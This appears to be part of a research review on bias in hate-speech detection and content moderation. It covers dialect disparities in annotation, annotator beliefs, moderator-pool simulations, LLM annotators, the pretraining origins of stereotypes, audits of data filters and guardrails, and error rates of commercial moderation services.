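| Crowdworkers, 48% in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The activists' labels produced one of the larger ratios, so their expertise in racism and sexism did not prevent the disparity. The classifier trained on the first academics' data reversed the disparity for one label, assigning "racism" to white-aligned tweets about twice as often, although it hardly ever used that label.

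The last column shows how much the gaps depend on vocabulary. The word appeared 15 times as often in the Black-aligned tweets. When only tweets containing it were compared, most of the gaps shrank and the one for hate speech disappeared or reversed. The word's effect on the gaps can't be assumed to be a fair reaction to bad language, because treating the word as abusive whoever uses it is one of the errors in question. Limiting the comparison to tweets with a given keyword also didn't always narrow the gap. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier from the last dataset labelled Black-aligned ones as hate speech 2.7 times as often.

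Davidson and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how tweets are chosen for labeling. Because abuse is rare, dataset builders often search for tweets containing words from a list of slurs. Some of those words are common in African American English, so tweets in that dialect are over-represented among those that annotators label offensive. Better annotators alone could not remove this selection bias.

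The ratios in the table are not false positive rates, because nobody had checked which of the test tweets were abusive. The two groups of users could differ in how often they write abuse. The model that identified the dialects also relied on word frequencies, which may have exaggerated the contrast between the groups.

### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied which annotators produce which labels. They had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were hostile to Black people but contained no swearing, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearwords but no slurs. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post.

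Annotators' beliefs strongly predicted how they rated the anti-Black posts. In the first study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and the scale accounted for about a third of the variation in annotators' average ratings. Annotators who thought hate speech harmful gave higher ratings (0.53), and conservatives gave lower ones (−0.44). Race mattered less, with Black annotators rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white annotators 3.59.

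For posts in African American English, the effects were small. People with more racist beliefs rated them as slightly more racist, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. In the second study, where posts could also contain swearing or slurs, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive, but this effect was also modest.

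Given these results, prejudice among annotators is unlikely to be the main cause of the dialect gap, and hiring more Black annotators would probably not close it by itself. However, the first study used only five posts in the dialect, none of which contained the reclaimed slurs that cause many of the disputes. Annotators' beliefs seem to matter much more for the opposite error, leaving racist posts up.

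Sap and colleagues also found a hint that a finished system's scores can reflect these beliefs. They compared their annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

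### Simulating different pools of moderators

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, asked who benefits when the make-up of a moderation team changes. They used 501,540 judgments by 16,221 American respondents on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Respondents had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, then chosen whether the site should allow it, remove it or decide by context.

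Groups differed in how often they wanted the same comments removed. In a model that also allowed for age, education and politics, the probability of asking for removal was 33 percent for women and 30 percent for men. It was 33 percent for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 31 percent for others. Black, Asian and Hispanic respondents all asked for removal more often than white respondents. Women did not rate the comments as more toxic than men did, so they seem to have had a lower threshold for asking for removal.

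The simulation has five steps:

1. Choose a make-up for the pool, such as 70 percent men, and weight the respondents so that its other characteristics stay close to those of the US population.
2. Draw 20 respondents to act as moderators, and collect every comment that at least one of them rated.
3. For each comment, pick at random one of the moderators who rated it. If that person had asked for removal, the comment goes.
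4. Take one group's own toxicity ratings, for example women's, and average them over all the comments and then over those that remain.
5. Express the drop as a percentage of the first average, and repeat everything 2,000 times with new moderators.

Suppose women rate four comments 0, 1, 3 and 4 for toxicity, an average of 2. If moderators remove the comment rated 4, the average falls 33 percent, to 1.33. If they remove the comment rated 1, the average rises to 2.33. A group therefore benefits when moderators remove the comments its members find most toxic, and removing more comments doesn't help by itself.

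Moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5 percent when men made up 10 percent of the labelers, and by 12 percent when men made up 90 percent. When the pool of labelers matched Reddit's moderators, about three-quarters of whom are men, the reduction was 15 percent for men and 12.1 percent for women. When the pool matched the US population, the reduction was 14.9 percent for men and 17.5 percent for women.

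Proportional representation affected groups differently. LGB people are about 6 percent of American adults in the survey Chen and Lee used, but LGB users caught up with other users only when more than about 40 percent of the moderators were LGB. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6 and 13.5 percent, in all four realistic pools, including the one that matched the population. Their reduction reached nearly 30 percent only when Black moderators dominated the pool.

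Part of the reason is that in a pool with 6 percent LGB moderators, other people make about 94 percent of the decisions. Majority voting makes this worse for a small group, because its members can be outvoted on every panel. When Chen and Lee had panels of five decide by majority, LGB users caught up only when about 70 percent of moderators were LGB, and Black users caught up with white users when about 60 percent were Black. These panel results relied on a model to estimate how respondents would have voted on comments they never saw.

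The respondents' voting adds to the problem. As their toxicity ratings rose, Black and LGB respondents became more likely to ask for removal, but less steeply than other respondents did. At the top of the scale, they were less likely to ask for removal than others who gave the same rating. Including them in the pool therefore only partly translates their views of what is toxic into removals. Chen and Lee don't establish why. Someone who has seen moderators remove harmless posts by people like themselves might reasonably hesitate to ask for more removals, but the data can't be used to test that.

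Measuring the reductions as percentages probably affects the size of these gaps, because the groups' ratings differed. Black and LGB respondents rated the same comments about 0.3 points higher than white and non-LGB respondents, when the average rating was about 1. If moderation lowers two groups' averages by the same 0.15 points, that is a 15 percent reduction from 1.0 but only 11.5 percent from 1.3. This can't fully explain the gaps, since Black users overtook white users when the pool was mostly Black.

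Second, fewer than half the comments had any rating from a Black respondent, and about three-quarters of those had only one. When the simulation picked a Black moderator, it often used that moderator's own rating to represent Black users in general. People tend to remove what they personally find toxic, so this overlap would exaggerate how much a small group gains from having its own members as moderators. The results for women are more reliable, because 82 percent of comments had ratings from at least two women.

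### Disagreement within groups

Choosing annotators by demographic group works best if members of a group agree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested for this agreement using slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. They asked 21 annotators who were Black, LGBTQIA+ or women to judge 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the targeted group and then supposing otherwise.

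The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. An alpha of 0.8 is considered high. For posts by supposed members of the group, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs. For posts with the n-word by a supposed outsider, it was −0.06, slightly worse than chance. Chen and Lee's respondents, drawn from the general population, judged all kinds of comments and had an alpha of 0.14. Shared identity clearly did not produce consensus, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison between the studies.

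Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post mentioned "a lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that upbringing, country and generation also contributed. Chance and colleagues recruited annotators through networks for AI researchers, gave them no training and don't claim that the results generalise. With so few annotators, the exact figures could easily change, but even a small sample can refute the assumption that any member of a group can supply the group's correct label.

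The annotators' answers also depended on who they thought was speaking, information that a text-only system does not have. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 when they imagined an author who was not Black, and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) approached the same question statistically, using four large datasets that record each annotator's labels, including the one Chen and Lee's data came from. They fitted models with up to 5,264 possible effects, covering annotators' traits, features of the text and combinations of the two. Their method pushes weak or uncertain effects towards zero, so only fairly clear ones remain.

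In the two datasets analysed whole, none of the effects that remained came from an annotator trait alone. Most came from features of the text, such as the number of hateful words, and some came from combinations of factors. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', and age made little difference among moderates but had opposite effects among strong liberals and strong conservatives. In a third dataset, whose annotators were split into two halves, the only trait that mattered in both was how much annotators valued protecting vulnerable people from harm.

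In Chen and Lee's source data, the only traits that held up in all three samples tested were whether the annotator was happy to see the comment and whether they thought the site should remove it. Both questions nearly repeat the question of whether the comment is toxic, so the result is less informative than it sounds.

Chen and Lee found effects of gender, race and sexuality in this data, but the two results are compatible. A gap of two or three percentage points is easy to detect in half a million judgments and can change what a large platform removes, but it barely helps predict any one annotator's judgment. Maurer and colleagues also used only about 16 percent of this dataset, which made small effects harder to find. For a company recruiting annotators, a quota by race or gender is a crude substitute for asking people what they believe, as Sap and colleagues' study of beliefs also suggested.

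### Too much removal and too little protection

The studies of African American English suggest that moderation removes too many posts by Black users, while Chen and Lee suggest that it protects Black users too little from the posts they read. A system can have both problems, because the first comes from false positives and the second from false negatives, in the terms of the earlier tables.

A classifier that relies heavily on individual words tends to both flag harmless posts and miss harmful ones. In an example from Sap and colleagues' 2019 paper, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent. One of the anti-Black posts in their later study, a question about why there is no white history month, contained no word that would appear on a list of slurs. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other,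 so reducing both requires a system that is better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

The first table in this section shows that the classifier trained on the larger collection makes both errors. It wrongly labelled 26 percent of tweets in African American English abusive, and it labelled harmless 30.5 percent of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam. If much of the racist abuse that Black users receive is in white-aligned English, those users would lose harmless posts and also see more abuse.

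None of these studies measured both errors for the same users on one platform. Chen and Lee's measure doesn't account for the person whose comment is removed, and their data don't identify commenters' dialects, so it is unclear whether a pool with more Black moderators would also wrongly remove fewer posts in African American English. Sap and colleagues' study of beliefs found no difference between Black and white annotators, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

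### Whether there is a correct label

Counting either kind of error assumes that someone can tell which posts are harmless. Dataset builders usually decide this by taking a vote among a few annotators or averaging their judgments, but if annotators disagree because they hold different values, the majority isn't obviously correct.

One response is to write a detailed standard and train every annotator to apply it. A platform that removes a post removes it for everybody, so it needs a single decision, and users can follow or challenge a rule only if they can read it. A written standard also defines what counts as an error, so an annotator who ignores a rule about quotations has made a mistake, whatever their values.

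Some evidence suggests that the wording of annotators' instructions can reduce racial bias. In one of Davidson and colleagues' five datasets, the instructions told annotators to judge the whole tweet and not to react to any particular word, and offered "offensive" as a separate category from "hate speech". Among tweets containing the variant of the n-word, the resulting classifier labelled 57.8 percent of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, against 64.5 percent of white-aligned ones. But it labelled more of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, and across all tweets this dataset had the largest disparities of the five. Sap and colleagues observe that detailed definitions may reduce disagreement, but annotators can apply a biased rule consistently, and racial bias turned up in datasets that used such definitions.

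The other response is to keep every annotator's label in the data. Suppose two women and three men judge a slur aimed at women, and only the women want it removed. A majority vote labels it "harmless", and the women's objections are lost from the training data. Maurer and colleagues found signs of such a split, in that women tended to rate posts containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men did. With all five labels, a developer can train a model to predict how opinion divides, or send contested posts to a person. Chen and Lee recommend "jury learning", a 2022 method in which the developer states which groups a model should reflect and in what proportions.

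Keeping the disagreement only postpones the decision, because somebody must still choose the jury or decide whether two objections out of five are enough to remove a post. A platform could instead let each user set their own filters. Chance and colleagues describe the drawbacks: users would have to manage abuse themselves, shared norms might fragment, and a filter that hides the n-word would also hide its reclaimed uses from the Black users who want to see them.

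The two approaches are compatible, because a company could store each person's label and still publish and enforce a single rule for removals. The labels would then show where the rule overrides the judgment of the people a post targets, which a majority vote hides. It would also help to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. More context could settle whether a post quotes a song or whether its author is Black, and the experiment with dialect suggests that such context changes many labels. Whether a platform should allow a reclaimed slur at all is a policy choice that more labels will not settle.

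### Language models as annotators

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have language models do it. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) found that replacing human annotators did not remove the bias against African American English. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 relabel seven hate-speech datasets, trained new classifiers on those labels, and ran the classifiers on tweets in African American English and in standard American English. The classifiers put tweets in African American English into categories such as "hate" and "abuse" more often, and had a higher false positive rate on them.

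Okpala and Cheng also tried the remedy from the 2019 experiment by telling the models which dialect a tweet was in. Human annotators had become more lenient with this information, but the models became harsher. People may have taken it as a reason to reconsider, while the models may have treated the name of the dialect as another sign of toxicity. An instruction that reduces bias in people may increase it in a model, so developers need to test its effect on models separately.

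Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) reports that signs of dialect in a text reversed language models' verdicts on hate speech more often than explicit statements of the speaker's identity did, but that larger models were more robust. However, *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), which compared 17 models on hate speech in Bangla, found that larger models were not consistently better and that small changes in the wording of the instructions often changed the labels.

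*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) compared human annotators with language models told to answer as a person of a given age, race or gender. Both were biased, but the models' biases differed significantly from those of the people. If a developer used such models to add under-represented groups to an annotator pool, the pool could therefore look representative without reproducing those groups' judgments.

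## Experiments that trace a model's bias to its training text

Language models that replace human annotators have biases of their own, and a common explanation is that they learned them from the internet. Researchers can test this by checking a model repeatedly while it trains, and by changing the text and training it again. Both methods give better evidence than finding the same stereotype in a model and in its training text, because the model might have learned the stereotype from people's ratings of its answers during post-training, or from other text that the researchers never examined.

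### Measuring a model's stereotypes

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different moments of its training. They tested these mainly with pairs of sentences. The English version of CrowS-Pairs they used has 1,677 pairs, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. A language model gives every sentence a probability. The researchers adjusted this for sentence length and counted how often the stereotyped version was more probable. A second collection, StereoSet, works in much the same way and has 2,106 items about race, profession, gender and religion.

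The change in a model's CrowS-Pairs score during training is more informative than its distance from 50 percent, the score that is supposed to mean the model has no overall preference. OLMo 2 1B is a small open model with about one billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Before training, it scored 46 percent overall, 57 percent on the pairs about gender and 21 percent on those about religion. Its parameters were still random and contained no stereotypes, so these differences must come from the wording of the pairs, perhaps from how the software splits words into pieces. The religion score more than doubled during pretraining, to 43 percent, although that final score alone would look like a mild preference against stereotypes.

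### When the bias appears

The overall CrowS-Pairs score of OLMo 2 1B rose from 46.1 to 59.7 percent during pretraining. Yahia and colleagues define the period when a model acquires bias as the one in which the score rises most sharply. For this model, that period is the first 130,000 of about 1.9 million training steps, or 6.82 percent of pretraining. By the end of it, the score was 58.1 percent, so nearly nine-tenths of the rise had happened. The score had already reached 54.9 percent at step 10,000, about half a percent of the way through pretraining. The model's general ability to predict text also improved fastest in the first 130,000 steps.

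Post-training barely changed the total score, which went from 59.75 to 59.69 percent. The score for race fell from 60.0 to 56.3 percent, and the one for gender rose from 62.2 to 65.6. The score for sexual orientation fell the most, from 48.4 to 40.9 percent, but this was a change of only seven pairs out of 93.

The researchers also looked inside four small models. They added random noise to a model's internal representation of the word for a group, such as "Italy" in a sentence about lazy Italians, which disrupted the cue for the stereotype. Then they put back one piece of the undisturbed computation at a time and measured how much of the original preference returned:

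Recovery = (preference after restoring − preference with noise) / (original preference − preference with noise)

A recovery value of 1 means that the piece restored the whole preference, and 0 means that it had no effect. For three of the models, the researchers had versions from before and after post-training, so they could also take the restored piece from the other version. Recovery was about the same as when the piece came from the same version, so post-training had left the parts of the computation that produce the preference largely intact. It did change the strength of some preferences, but in no consistent direction. Stereotypes about professions became 14.1 percent stronger in OLMo 2 and 8.9 percent weaker in Llama 3.2, a model from Meta.

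Post-training cannot be the original source of these preferences, because the model had them before post-training began. Until then, the model had only been trained on text, so in a broad sense the text caused the bias. But a developer who wants to remove the bias needs to know which text caused it.

### Words that occur together

Yahia and colleagues suspected that models pick up stereotypes from words that often appear near each other. They measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

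PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Here u is the word for the group, v is the description, and the two count as occurring together if they are within 40 words of each other. For each test item, the researchers took the group's PMI with the stereotyped description and subtracted its PMI with the opposite one. Suppose "Italy" appears near "lazy" 400 times and near "diligent" 100 times, but "lazy" is twice as common a word as "diligent". Dividing the fourfold difference by two makes the link with "lazy" twice as strong, so the difference in PMI is log₂ 2, or 1.

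They calculated these differences from samples of the text used to train OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, an older open model. They then ranked the test items by this difference and by how strongly the model preferred the stereotype, and checked whether the two rankings agreed after allowing for word frequency and sentence length. Before training, the rankings were unrelated. From training step 2,000 onwards, the relationship was positive and statistically significant for both models and both collections of sentences, and it persisted in OLMo 2 after post-training.

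This evidence is still correlational. If "Italy" and "lazy" often occur together, the text around them probably also contains jokes and anecdotes that convey the same stereotype without using either word, and the model could have learned from those. Counting nearby words also doesn't distinguish documents that repeat a stereotype from those that argue against it.

### Editing documents and training again

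An experiment can separate these possibilities by changing the words and leaving everything else alone. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a general method for doing this:

1. Choose test questions on which a checkpoint shows the behaviour of interest.
2. Find documents that may have contributed to it in the batch of text the model read just before that checkpoint.
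3. Edit or replace those documents.
4. Go back to the previous checkpoint, train on the altered batch in the same order and with the same settings, and compare the result with the original.

The method works only with models whose developer publishes the training text, the order in which the model read it and the intermediate checkpoints. The researchers used the one-billion- and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, which meet these conditions. They also repeated the training on the unedited text, because even identical runs gave slightly different results. They attributed these differences to how the work is split across many processors.

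To measure gender bias, the researchers used WinoBias, a set of 783 sentence pairs. One sentence reads "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," and the other in the pair has "he" instead of "she." The model has to identify which profession the pronoun refers to, and bias is the difference in accuracy between sentences that match a profession's stereotype and sentences that go against it. The researchers selected pairs where the model got only the stereotyped version right. Then, in every document in the batch that mentioned one of the professions from those pairs, they changed the pronouns to the less expected gender.

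Retraining narrowed the accuracy gap in both sizes of model, for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female. The smaller model was more biased to begin with and improved more. The retrained models differed only in the pronouns in their training text, so this is direct evidence that the pairing of pronouns and professions in pretraining text contributes to gender bias. The result agrees with a 2023 experiment by Biderman and colleagues, who swapped pronouns late in the pretraining of Pythia models.

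The edits covered only 500 training steps for the smaller model, about 0.03 percent of its full pretraining, and 150 for the larger one. Nadkarni and colleagues did not continue training to the end, so the effect might have faded once the model went back to unedited text. The edit was also crude, because it changed every pronoun in a matching document, whoever the pronoun referred to. In a page about a particular male engineer, "he" would have become "she". That is acceptable in an experiment on causes, but a developer could hardly edit a whole corpus this way without teaching the model false things about real people.

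Their parallel experiments on factual knowledge suggest that nearby words are only part of the explanation. To stop a model learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they replaced documents in the latest batch that mentioned both Paris and France. Accuracy on such facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, which was 17 to 44 percent of the batch. The model may have learned the facts from earlier batches or by combining information from several documents. If models learn stereotypes in the same way, removing the sentences that state them openly would leave some of the bias.

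### Different training text, different scores

Developers choose sources of training text, decide how much of each to use and filter out what they consider poor, but they rarely edit individual documents. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that other researchers had trained, each with about one billion parameters, that differed only in these choices, or "data recipe". CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0 to 59.8 percent and StereoSet scores from 59.4 to 63.7. The table shows some of the changes.

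| Change to the training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon and Common Crawl: keep the top 10% by a quality classifier | 56.1 → 59.8 | 61.7 → 63.7 |
| DCLM: keep the top 10% by the same classifier | 59.2 → 57.3 | 61.9 → 62.9 |
| DCLM: keep the top 10% by educational value | 59.2 → 55.4 | 61.9 → 60.3 |
| DCLM: keep the top 3% by educational value | 59.2 → 52.0 | 61.9 → 60.0 |
| Dolma: remove Reddit | 56.2 → 56.3 | 61.0 → 60.4 |
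| Dolma: remove a set of instructions and answers | 56.2 → 55.3 | 61.0 → 61.4 |

Falcon, DCLM and Dolma are large collections made mostly of web pages. Filtering with the same quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score for one of them and lowered it for another. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50 percent, but raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other. Mixing sources also had unpredictable effects. A model trained on three-quarters DCLM and one-quarter Dolma scored 63.5 percent on StereoSet, higher than models trained on either collection alone.

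Some of this inconsistency is probably due to chance. The researchers compared ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters, trained on the same text with different random seeds, which set the model's initial parameter values and the order of the text. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8 to 52.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. On the 72 pairs about physical appearance, they ranged from 46 to 65 percent. If the larger models vary as much, chance alone would give the difference between two of them a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The comparison included only one seed for each recipe, so the fall from 59.2 to 57.3 percent could easily be due to chance.

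The fall to 52.0 percent is about four times that standard deviation. The model with that score was trained on the 3 percent of DCLM that a classifier rated most educational. Yahia and colleagues emphasise that filtering had inconsistent effects, but in their detailed results all four filters of this type lowered both scores, one of them only slightly. Educational text may contain fewer stereotypes. It may also contain less about everyday life, in which case the model would have learned less about social groups in general, including stereotypes about them.

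The researchers conclude that effective correction has to happen during pretraining and can't rely on post-training, but their results only partly support this. They show that ordinary post-training doesn't change these preferences, but it wasn't designed to remove stereotypes, and a method that was might do better. A later section covers trials of such methods. If nobody can predict the effects of most recipe changes, a developer told to fix the problem in pretraining can so far only try several recipes and measure the results, which is affordable with a small model but very expensive with a large one.

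A model can also rate a stereotyped sentence as more probable without ever showing it to a user, and post-training mostly aims to change what models write. The researchers did test models by having them answer questions, but many of the small models favoured particular answer letters whatever the question, so their scores were unreliable. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters. Today's leading models are much more capable, and post-training may affect them differently.

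### What pretraining filters remove

Filters also determine whose writing a model learns from. The best-known early example is the blocklist used for C4, a corpus of web pages that Google researchers published in 2020 and used to train a model called T5. The list was mostly sexual vocabulary, and the researchers discarded every page that contained any word on it, whatever the context. Dodge and colleagues showed in 2021 that this removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English, along with harmless pages about gay and transgender people.

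In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted documents in C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8 percent. It reduced the number that software classified as African American English from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37 percent. Even without the blocklist, such documents were only 0.11 percent of the corpus. The share was similarly small in the other corpora the researchers examined, and lowest in FineWeb-Edu, at 0.0009 percent. FineWeb-Edu consists of pages selected for educational value, the criterion that lowered the stereotype scores in the previous experiment. A developer who filters for educational text might reduce stereotypes but also remove nearly everything written in this dialect.

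These counts depend on software that was trained on tweets to identify dialects and makes many mistakes on web pages. Three annotators who are native speakers of African American English checked a sample. They found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the documents with the software's lowest confidence scores, but in only 23 percent of those with the highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The blocklist therefore removed a large share of the documents the software labeled as African American English, but some of those documents were not the everyday speech of Black Americans.

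The documents that did contain the dialect were often poor examples of it. The annotators thought 51 percent of those in the filtered corpus were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were marketing from companies imitating the dialect, and at least 12 percent of the documents the software had picked out overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed with one another on this no more than by chance. Simply keeping more of what the filters discard might therefore give a model more caricatures to learn from.

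Most developers now use classifiers alongside or instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of web texts classified as African American English and as the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters gave African American English lower average scores, and a lower score makes a text more likely to be removed. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, though it contains hardly any of the dialect. The texts were not paired, and the two groups also differed in subject and length, so the scores may reflect something other than dialect. A lower average score also doesn't show how many documents a developer would lose, because that depends on the threshold for removal.

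Filters can affect whom the training data mentions as well as whose writing it includes. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven of the filters they found. Many developers don't describe their filters in enough detail for others to copy them, a problem that a later section discusses. The researchers took samples of web pages, each sample containing about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the percentage of mentions that six of the filters removed. The seventh removed very little from any group. "Post-colonial" means people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

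| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity classifier | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

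The filters meant to remove harmful text removed a larger share of mentions of women than of mentions of men. The quality filters removed a larger share of mentions of men, and far more text overall. They could not replace the harm filters, because about nine in ten of the sentences flagged by the harm filters remained after the Wikipedia filter.

Filtering changes the balance between the sexes less than the table may suggest. Women made up 21.5 percent of the mentions before any filtering. By the table's figures, the C4 blocklist reduces that to about 21.2 percent, and the Reddit-based quality filter raises it to about 24.7 percent. Nearly all of the imbalance was already in the web pages. But the blocklist does change which women remain. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. A developer may well want to remove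 such pages, in which case some of the gap between women and men is intended.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues extended this work to guardrails, models that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. They compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails from different developers. The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8 percent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, flagged 68.3 and 43.6 percent. The blocklist and all three guardrails also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

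These percentages are easy to misread because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 10 about the first group, and the blocklist is responsible for eight of them. They flag 100 about the second, and the blocklist is responsible for 50. The blocklist's rate is higher for the first group (80 percent versus 50 percent), but the second group loses far more sentences. The audit shows that the blocklist plays a larger part when filters flag text about transgender people, but not how much of all the text about them the filters remove.

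The highest rates were for Central America, where the blocklist flagged 99.3 percent of sentences and Meta's Llama Guard flagged 95.9 percent. Repetitive pages such as sex advertisements probably made up most of the sentences in this group, since it is unlikely that nearly all writing about a region contains sexual vocabulary. Stranisci and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

They also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. One of the filters flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart. But the researchers chose many sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the error rate on ordinary text is probably lower. Two students from one research group are also too few to settle what text a language model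 should be trained on.

None of these three studies trained a model on the filtered text. They show that filters change the mix of writers and subjects in a corpus, but they don't show whether that change makes a model treat anyone worse. The comparison of data recipes used models trained on differently filtered text, but it measured stereotypes and didn't test how the models responded to dialect.

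### Prejudice against a dialect

In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported such a prejudice in finished models. They gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race, and had the models judge the writers. The models associated African American English with more negative character traits and less prestigious jobs. In mock criminal cases, they were more likely to convict its speakers and to choose the death penalty over life imprisonment. When the prompts explicitly mentioned Black people, the same models tended to describe them in much more favourable words. Training on human feedback had made these descriptions more positive but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

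The newest model in that work was GPT-4, so its results don't describe current systems. The 2025 work described earlier, on hate-speech verdicts, found that dialect affected larger models less, but classifying a post is a different task from judging the person who wrote it.

The cause of the prejudice is also uncertain. Models might learn it from what people write about Black Americans, caricatures of the dialect, too few examples of the dialect, or biased toxicity labels. A direct test would be to train two models on C4, one with the blocklist and one without, and give both the same mock cases.

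### Bias in text that never mentions the group

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic text, which other models have written. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that a bias about a social group can pass into a model through synthetic text that never mentions the group. They demonstrated this in three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. In such text, a count of how often the group's name appears near an insult would be zero, and a filter that reads one document at a time could let all of it through. Because inspecting the training data can miss such a bias, developers also have to test the model's outputs.

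## Audits of automated content moderation

Outsiders can test a moderation system without seeing its training data. They send it text and compare the scores it returns for different groups. This is easiest with the moderation services that technology companies offer to other websites, because researchers can sign up as customers.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of these services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Jigsaw's Perspective API. The researchers sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and its customers include the New York Times. OpenAI uses its own service to filter hate speech in ChatGPT.

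### Errors on harmless and hateful text

The audit used four collections of labelled English text. Civil Comments contains fairly long reader comments from news sites, while HateXplain contains short posts in which the abuse is mostly explicit. SBIC concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, and much of its hateful text contains no slurs. Each cell in the table shows the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate, both in percent.

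| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

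OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2 percent on the hateful sentences in ToxiGen is probably a misprint, because the accuracy reported for the same test implies about 54 percent. With that correction, every service except Google's missed more than half of those sentences. On HateXplain, where abuse is explicit, every service wrongly flagged at least 41 percent of the harmless posts.

Perspective did much better on Civil Comments than on the other three collections. It scored a hateful comment higher than a harmless one about 97 percent of the time on Civil Comments, close to the 97 to 99 percent in Jigsaw's own documentation. The figure was 70 to 83 percent on the others. Jigsaw also published Civil Comments, so its tests may have used text unusually similar to what the service was built for.

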